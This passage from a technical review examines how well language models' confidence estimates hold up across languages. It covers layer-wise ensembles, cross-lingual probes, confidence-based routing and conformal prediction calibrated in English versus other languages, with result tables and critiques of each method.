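Huang and colleagues reduced the damage with label smoothing. Ordinary training gives the correct next token a target probability of 1. Label smoothing lowers that target slightly and spreads the remainder over the other tokens, which discourages extreme confidence. With label smoothing, ECE on GlobalMMLU was 3.2% or 3.8%, depending on the fine-tuning data, and accuracy barely changed. Calibration improved in all the languages, even though the fine-tuning data included no low-resource ones. Because label smoothing is applied during training, it isn't available to developers who only run models.

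### Confidence from earlier layers

For models that are already trained, Zhou and colleagues propose taking confidence from layers before the last. They use the logit lens to read the probability each layer gives to the model's final answer. In English, calibration on MMMLU improved steadily up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best a few layers before the last, starting at about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3. In German, the ECE was more than 13 points lower at layer 29 than at the final layer, and in Hindi it was more than 16 points lower.

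Their explanation is that the last layers specialise in English output. The evidence for this is indirect, and low ECE at an earlier layer can have a simpler cause. A layer that gives every answer a low score will look well calibrated when most answers are wrong, even if its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. This could explain the result on MGSM in Bengali, where 18% of the sampled answers were right and the margin had an ECE of 66.0% at the last layer and 1.6% at layer 23.

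The remedy, Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE), works separately for each language:

1. The program runs the model on labelled questions in the language and calculates the ECE of every layer.
2. It keeps the layers whose ECE is lower than the last layer's.
3. For a new question, it averages the probabilities that these layers give to the model's answer.
4. If the developer wants, it then rescales the average with temperature scaling or isotonic regression, fitted to that language.

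The model's answers stay the same, and only their confidence changes. The table gives results for a sample of Belebele:

| Method | LLaMA3: ECE | Brier | AUROC | Aya: ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 17.7 | 20.4 | 0.69 | 15.7 | 19.1 | 0.73 |
| Last layer, isotonic | 11.1 | 19.1 | 0.69 | 8.3 | 16.4 | 0.73 |
| LACE | 7.1 | 14.4 | 0.76 | 10.2 | 17.8 | 0.70 |
| LACE, isotonic | 5.8 | 14.5 | 0.74 | 4.8 | 16.7 | 0.68 |

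LACE improved all three measures for LLaMA3, so it did more than rescale the scores. On MMMLU, it lowered the reported ECE from 22.4% to 6.0%, though that figure may share the weighting problem. It also lowered the Brier score from 23.0% to 20.5% and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. The evidence for LACE is weaker for Aya. Isotonic regression on the last layer gave a better Brier score than LACE, whether or not LACE was combined with isotonic regression, and LACE lowered AUROC.

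The comparison also favours LACE because Zhou and colleagues fitted its correction separately for each language, but fitted the last layer's correction once for all languages together. Fitting isotonic regression to the last layer separately for each language would show how much the earlier layers add. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, choosing layers by language was not clearly better than using one earlier layer for all languages. With isotonic regression, the single layer had a Brier score of 13.8% and an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 15.4% and 0.79 for LACE, though LACE had the lower ECE.

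LACE requires access to the model's hidden states, as well as labelled questions in every language. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 questions per language. With 500, LACE selected nearly the same layers, with an average overlap of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with 100 the overlap fell to 0.51. Languages with few labelled questions are often the ones that most need better calibration. Errors in identifying the language matter less, since mislabelling the language of 20% of the questions raised LLaMA3's ECE on MMMLU only from 6.0% to 6.3%.

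LACE made calibration in English worse on both tests of generated answers. Averaged over repeated splits of the data, it lowered ECE on MGSM from 38.4% to 19.3% outside English but raised it from 14.8% to 18.1% in English. On MKQA, it lowered ECE from 25.7% to 21.1% outside English but raised it from 15.5% to 18.2% in English. Each language had only 100 examples, divided between choosing layers and testing them, so LACE may have chosen poor layers for English by chance. A developer could avoid the worse calibration in English by keeping the last layer for that language.

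### How speakers of different languages read hedges

Most users see a model's confidence only in phrases such as "I'm fairly sure", never as a probability. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) examines how people read such phrases in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. GPT-5 mini wrote 80 answers in each language at four levels of certainty. For each answer, 7 to 10 native speakers estimated the lowest and highest probability of being right that the AI seemed to assign to it.

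The average range was 39 to 61% in English, 34 to 60% in Japanese and 47 to 69% in Italian. Italian and Hindi speakers gave relatively high figures to the least certain phrases, and Japanese speakers gave relatively low figures to the most certain ones. Speakers of the same language also disagreed. For a quarter of the Japanese phrases, the ranges they gave fell into two groups that did not overlap. One such phrase means roughly "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now", and readers seemed to disagree about whether it expressed almost no confidence or a moderate amount.

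These differences may come partly from the phrases as well as from the readers. GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, so its "low confidence" phrases may be stronger in Italian than in Japanese. Either way, a model could express the same doubt in both languages and leave an Italian reader more confident than a Japanese one.

Terranova and colleagues also tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Option probabilities had the lowest ECE, followed by agreement among ten samples, hedges and stated percentages. Averaged over all methods, ECE was significantly lower in English than in every other language except French. Part of the gap came from lower accuracy in the other languages, but language still made a difference after they controlled for accuracy.

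Instruction tuning generally made confidence based on option probabilities or agreement worse calibrated, in line with Huang and colleagues' results, but better at separating right from wrong answers. It improved the calibration of confidence that models express in words or percentages.

The order changed when five of the models answered without seeing the options. Hedges then had a lower ECE (49.0%) than average token probability (53.7%). Neither was much better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.56 for hedges and 0.55 for token probability.

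### Tokens and paraphrases

Terranova and colleagues suggest that token probabilities do badly on open questions because they measure fluency, and that differences in tokenization and answer length add noise. A made-up example shows how this could affect languages differently. Suppose a model gives a name a probability of 0.8 in English, where it is a single token. In Bengali the same name takes four tokens. The first, which determines whose name it is, also has a probability of 0.8, and the other three, which only complete the spelling, have 0.99 each:

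| | English, one token | Bengali, four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the probabilities | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The model's uncertainty about the name is the same in both languages, but the geometric mean makes it look much more confident in Bengali because the easily predicted tokens outweigh the one that matters. This may partly explain why LLaMA3's average token probability stayed so high on MGSM in Bengali, though Zhou and colleagues did not test it. Margins averaged over tokens have the same weakness. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid it because the answer is a single letter.

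The discrete version of semantic entropy avoids it too, but depends on how well the entailment model works in the language. Suppose ten sampled answers all mean the same thing, but a weak entailment model misses some paraphrases and splits the answers into clusters of six, three and one. The entropy is then 0.90 instead of 0, and the system may withhold a correct answer. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the entailment model treats different names in an unfamiliar script as equivalent, it merges conflicting answers into one cluster, and the entropy is 0 even though the model is guessing.

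Off-target output can cause the same false alarms. If a model writes a town's name in Bengali script in five samples and in Latin letters in the other five, a program that compares spellings will report an agreement of 0.5 even though all ten answers are the same. Zhou, Xue and Terranova and their colleagues did not include semantic entropy in their comparisons, so their results do not show how large these effects are. A developer could measure them by having speakers of each language check a sample of the clusters.

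## Can confidence methods built in English guide decisions in other languages?

A developer who tests a system in English may pick one confidence threshold and use it for every language. Suppose the threshold lets the system answer 600 of 1,000 English questions, and 90% of those answers are right. The table compares English with two other languages, using invented figures:

| | English | Language A | Language B |
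|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model gets right | 660 | 480 | 660 |
| Questions the system answers | 600 | 600 | 300 |
| Accuracy among answered | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| Wrong answers given | 60 | 180 | 15 |
| Right answers withheld | 120 | 60 | 375 |

In language A, the model is less accurate than in English but equally confident, so the share of its answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. In language B, it is as accurate as in English but less confident, so the system withholds more than half of the right answers. Both problems occur in practice. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B was underconfident outside English, while Du and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were more overconfident in other languages than in English.

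The developer could instead have the system answer the 60% of questions with the highest confidence scores in each language. That would help speakers of language B, but speakers of language A would still get 180 wrong answers. To bring the error rate in language A down to 10%, the system would have to answer fewer questions in that language, and the developer would need labelled examples in language A to find out how many fewer.

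### Who gets the larger model

To save compute, some systems send every question to a small model first, then pass the ones it is least confident about to a larger model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* simulated this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu with pairs of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the larger ones 3 to 4 billion. All questions were multiple-choice, and confidence was the margin between the top two options.

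The table shows accuracy for the three pairs, and how many points confidence added over escalating a random half of the questions:

| Task | Small models | Larger models | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 54–75% | 83–86% | 2.5–5.6 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 37–49% | 63–74% | 1.4–4.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | 15–21% | 24–29% | Clear only for Llama 3.2, at 1.1 |

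Sending a random half of the questions to the larger model captures half of the larger model's advantage, which on Belebele is 13 to 16 points, so confidence added fairly little even where it worked. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, the margin identified the errors that the larger model would correct with an average AUROC of only 0.51, because the small models were often highly confident in wrong answers. A perfect choice of questions would have raised accuracy to between 33% and 36%, compared with 20 to 25% when questions were chosen by confidence.

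Ranking all four languages together also gave them unequal access to the larger model, with the share of questions escalated differing by up to 30 percentage points between languages. If half of all questions were escalated, for example, the share could be 65% in one language and 35% in another. On Belebele the larger models were right 26 to 33 points more often, so with otherwise random selection, the language with fewer escalations would gain about 8 to 10 points less accuracy. The languages most at risk are those in which the small model is confidently wrong, since the system never escalates those errors.

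Ranking the questions within each language and escalating the same share from each removed the gap with little loss of average accuracy. But equal shares don't guarantee equal accuracy, because a language in which the small model makes more errors may need a larger share.

Margins come from softmax probabilities, which can also be unreliable in tasks other than routing. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) had models separate complex sentences from simple ones in several languages. Softmax-based scores were reliable on familiar text in high-resource languages but less so in low-resource settings.

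Confidence may transfer across languages more easily when a program only compares options for the same question, because the languages don't need to share a threshold. In *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026), a program chose the reasoning steps the model was most certain about. On 100 mathematics problems translated into Danish, accuracy started lower than in English but improved by a similar proportion. Danish is closely related to English, though, and 100 problems is a small test.

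### Applying a probe to new languages

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tested whether a confidence score learned in one language works in others without further training. Their probe takes a weighted average of a model's hidden states across its layers and predicts whether the answer is right. They trained it on French so they could test it on a closely related language, Spanish, as well as on English, Polish, Russian and Japanese. The questions came from MKQA and the part of Global-MMLU that makes sense without answer options.

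The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The figures in brackets are for a probe trained on the test language itself:

| Test language | MKQA, AUROC | MKQA, ECE (%) | Global-MMLU, AUROC | Global-MMLU, ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 (0.83) | 20 (11) | 0.74 (0.77) | 21 (17) |
| English | 0.70 (0.78) | 22 (13) | 0.72 (0.76) | 24 (19) |
| Polish | 0.73 (0.82) | 24 (11) | 0.75 (0.79) | 27 (16) |
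| Russian | 0.80 (0.79) | 16 (11) | 0.72 (0.80) | 42 (14) |
| Japanese | 0.64 (0.87) | 16 (7) | 0.72 (0.79) | 31 (16) |

The French probe still ranked answers usefully in most of these languages, but its calibration was worse than the local probe's in all ten comparisons. In the worst case, Russian on Global-MMLU, the model answered 22% of the questions correctly. If the probe was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 64%, so a 60% threshold chosen in French would let many wrong Russian answers through.

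Kyriakou and colleagues repeated the test with every language as the source and found that ranking generally got worse as the languages became less similar. Calibration depended more on whether the model was about equally accurate in both languages. But accuracy can't fully explain the calibration results, because on Global-MMLU the model scored 22 or 23% in Polish, Russian and Japanese, while the ECE ranged from 27% to 42%.

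Methods that need no training were no safer. In Japanese on MKQA, the average token probability ranked answers much better than the French probe, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its ECE was 56%. P(True) had an ECE of 13%, but a score near zero for every answer would produce almost the same ECE, because the model's accuracy was 12%. A threshold on such a score would reject nearly every answer.

GPT-4.1 graded the answers and was least reliable in Japanese, where it mostly erred by marking correct answers wrong. This may have made the Japanese results look worse than they were. The languages tested are also mostly European and fairly high-resource, so the test provides little evidence about Swahili or Tamil.

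*MultiHaluDet* tests a more elaborate detector on a wider range of languages. The detector summarises the hidden states at 32 depths of the model, passes the summaries through a small neural network and combines six classifiers to judge whether an answer is unsupported. With Mistral-7B on HaluEval, the detector's AUROC was 0.98 in English, 0.89 in Bangla and 0.79 in Amharic. The best rival method scored 0.95, 0.78 and 0.62, so the gap was largest in Amharic, where both methods scored lowest.

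These scores are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. The paper says that the method needs no language-specific fine-tuning, but it doesn't make clear whether the detector learned only from English examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the questions and answers from English, so the test didn't cover mistakes that Mistral makes when it writes in Amharic. On the other dataset, TriviaQA, the right answers came from the dataset and the wrong ones from a small language model. A detector could partly separate them by differences in style or length, which can survive translation. AUROC also doesn't show whether one cut-off would suit all four languages.

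### Feedback and reasoning in a different language

Instead of transferring a confidence score between languages, a developer can have the model work in a language it handles better. This might be necessary because, when Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) took English methods for deciding when a model should decline to answer and applied them directly to other languages, performance gaps between high- and low-resource languages reached 20.5%. In low-resource languages, Aya-13B sometimes stated the same confidence, such as 0.8, for nearly every question, so any threshold would accept almost all of its answers or almost none.

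Their remedy has the model propose an answer, comment on it in three languages related to the language of the question, and then read the comments and judge whether the answer is true. If the verdict is false, the system declines. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, meaning right answers given and wrong answers withheld, on school and professional questions that a machine had translated:

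| Language of the comments | Aya-13B, high-resource | Aya-13B, low-resource | GPT-4, high-resource | GPT-4, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That of the question | 51.2 | 55.1 | 72.8 | 61.3 |
| English | 61.1 | 59.9 | 78.9 | 61.7 |
| Three random languages | 54.0 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 63.1 |
| Three related languages | 63.1 | 63.5 | 78.5 | 67.8 |

Related languages worked best for the seven low-resource languages, which included Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Comparisons between high- and low-resource languages are less informative, because the measure also rises with accuracy. A model that answers every question and gets 75% right scores 75.

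Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, compared nine confidence methods in 22 languages on multiple-choice questions. They left the questions in the original language but prompted the models to reason in English. This substantially improved the uncertainty estimates for low-resource languages and closed the gap with high-resource ones. They conclude that the models mostly understand the questions but have trouble generating text in the original language.

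Token probabilities worked best for smaller models and stated confidence for larger ones, so a developer who chooses a method using a small model should test it again before switching to a larger model.

The result seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that comments in English were less useful than comments in related languages, but the tests differ in important ways. Feng and colleagues used older models and changed only the language of comments on a finished answer, while Alfarano and colleagues changed the language in which the models worked out the answer.

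English is not always the best language for finding an answer. Diskind and colleagues found that working through English improved factual recall by 12% on one benchmark and 9% on another, while letting the model choose a language after considering where the fact came from improved it by 16% and 15%. They measured accuracy, not confidence, so a system might do best by finding the answer in one language and judging it in another.

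Translating the prompt changes both accuracy and calibration. Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, gave two models multiple-choice questions in the original language, in English, or in both. The table shows accuracy and then ECE, both in percent, for their low-resource group, Urdu and Yoruba:

| Model and test | Original language | English | Both |
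|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Belebele | 46.0 / 9.4 | 85.4 / 6.5 | 81.7 / 9.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-ProX-Lite | 28.6 / 12.8 | 35.9 / 18.2 | 44.6 / 17.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Belebele | 44.6 / 12.4 | 44.3 / 12.8 | 44.3 / 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-ProX-Lite | 23.5 / 10.0 | 29.4 / 13.1 | 33.7 / 13.5 |

On MMLU-ProX-Lite, English prompts made both models more accurate but less well calibrated, so a threshold fitted to one kind of prompt may not suit another. Llama's result on Belebele is puzzling because a model should score about the same on prompts entirely in English, whatever language the questions came from. Qwen did, but Llama scored 82% for the high-resource group and 44% for this group.

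Mitra and Agrawal also built a system that adds English to the prompt only when the model's original answer seems unreliable. They report better accuracy and calibration in low-resource languages. But the system relies on layers selected using only 20 examples per resource group, and Zhou and colleagues' similar method selected layers inconsistently even with 100 examples per language.

### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

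Reasoning in English can't help if the model has misread the question, because it then reasons about the wrong problem. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) examined wrong answers caused by such misreadings on easy mathematics problems. The models' reasoning often included doubts about the question's meaning, but the final answers were confident, so a person or program that sees only the final answer misses those doubts. One of the examples is a question in Swahili.

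Asking a model whether it has understood a question isn't a reliable way to decide if it needs an English translation. Kang and Kim compared ways of making this decision for Qwen3-8B across ten languages and four sets of questions. They scored each method with macro-F1, which averages performance on the cases that need translation and those that don't, with 100 as a perfect score. Asking the model scored 48.6, close to what a coin toss would give, while a separately trained detector scored 68.5.

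On the hardest mathematics problems, the detector called for an English translation of 63.5% of the questions already in English, so it seems to have treated difficulty as misunderstanding. Kang and Kim's own method scored 70.5 but requires retraining the model. They trained the model on questions in Arabic, Thai and Swahili, and it also learned to request translations for Yoruba and Zulu.

Even when a model expresses doubt in its answer, the effect on readers depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models* (2025) found that models hedge more in Japanese than in English, but that bilingual speakers were more likely to disregard a Japanese hedge than its English translation. The risk of relying on a wrong answer therefore remained high in both languages.

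### Guarantees calibrated in English

A conformal threshold has a guarantee only for questions that are exchangeable with the calibration questions. For multiple-choice questions, the method usually returns a set of options. It takes the probability that the model gave the right option in each calibration question and finds a threshold that about 90% of those probabilities reach. For a new question, it keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold.

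Suppose the English cut-off is 0.08, but in Tamil the model gives only 75% of the right options a probability of at least 0.08. The Tamil sets will then contain the right answer 75% of the time instead of 90%, and the output won't show the shortfall. English and Tamil questions aren't exchangeable if the right options generally score lower in Tamil.

Pooling the languages doesn't solve the problem, because the guarantee applies only to average coverage, the share of all sets that contain the right answer. High coverage in English can offset low coverage in Tamil.

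The guarantee can break under changes much smaller than a new language, which changes both the questions and the scores. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained model the same but varied settings such as the temperature and the numerical precision of the parameters. Across eight models, they found that tests with matching settings can substantially overstate the coverage a system achieves after its settings change.

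The closest test across languages calibrated each language separately. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, used Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, a Llama 2 model extended for Arabic. The table gives results for a target of 90%, after temperature scaling:

| | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
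| Accuracy | 56% | 43% | 37% | 31% |
| Fitted temperature | 8.7 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Sets containing the right option | 90.5% | 90.1% | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| Average share of options in the set | 63% | 78% | 86% | 89% |
| Sets containing every option | 25% | 40% | 55% | 67% |

Coverage was on target everywhere, at 80% and 95% as well as at 90%. But when a model was less accurate, its sets had to be larger, and a set containing every option is no use to the user. Randomly chosen sets would need 90% of the options to reach 90% coverage, and the Arabic sets from Jais were barely smaller. Local calibration can therefore restore the coverage guarantee without making the answers useful.

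Mariya did not apply the English cut-off to the Arabic questions, which would have tested the transfer directly. The two sets of exam questions also differ in subject and level, so the differences may not be due to language. The fitted temperatures allow a rough estimate of how the English correction would work in Arabic. If one option is 1.5 times as likely as another after the Arabic correction, the English correction would make it about 1.7 times as likely for Qwen and 2.0 times for Jais. The English correction would be far better than none, but it would leave both models overconfident in Arabic.

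The scoring program can also carry over an English assumption. Jais often answered Arabic questions with the Arabic letter for an option, but the program at first counted only Latin letters. On the full Arabic set, Latin letters alone captured an average of 48% of the next-token probability, compared with 93% for both scripts together. Counting both scripts changed the chosen option on 35% of the questions but barely changed accuracy.

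Calibrating separately for each language requires correctly labelled questions that resemble those its speakers ask, and the same model settings that will be used in practice. Nine labelled questions are enough to compute a cut-off for 90% coverage, but the cut-off depends heavily on which nine are chosen. With 50 questions, the coverage achieved typically varies by about 4 percentage points from one calibration set to another, and with 1,000 it varies by about 1 point.

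Statisticians have developed methods that need less matching data. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) deals with changes in the mix of groups that a system serves. In its test on detecting unsupported output, ordinary conformal prediction came close to the target on average but varied more than the adapted method. The groups could be languages, but the calibration data would still need examples from each language.

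*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions whose meaning is similar to the new one. This improved coverage across subjects in MMLU, but it might not help across languages. If the similarity measure treats a Tamil question and its English translation as nearly identical, the calibration questions will get nearly the same weights for both, even if the model is much less accurate in Tamil.
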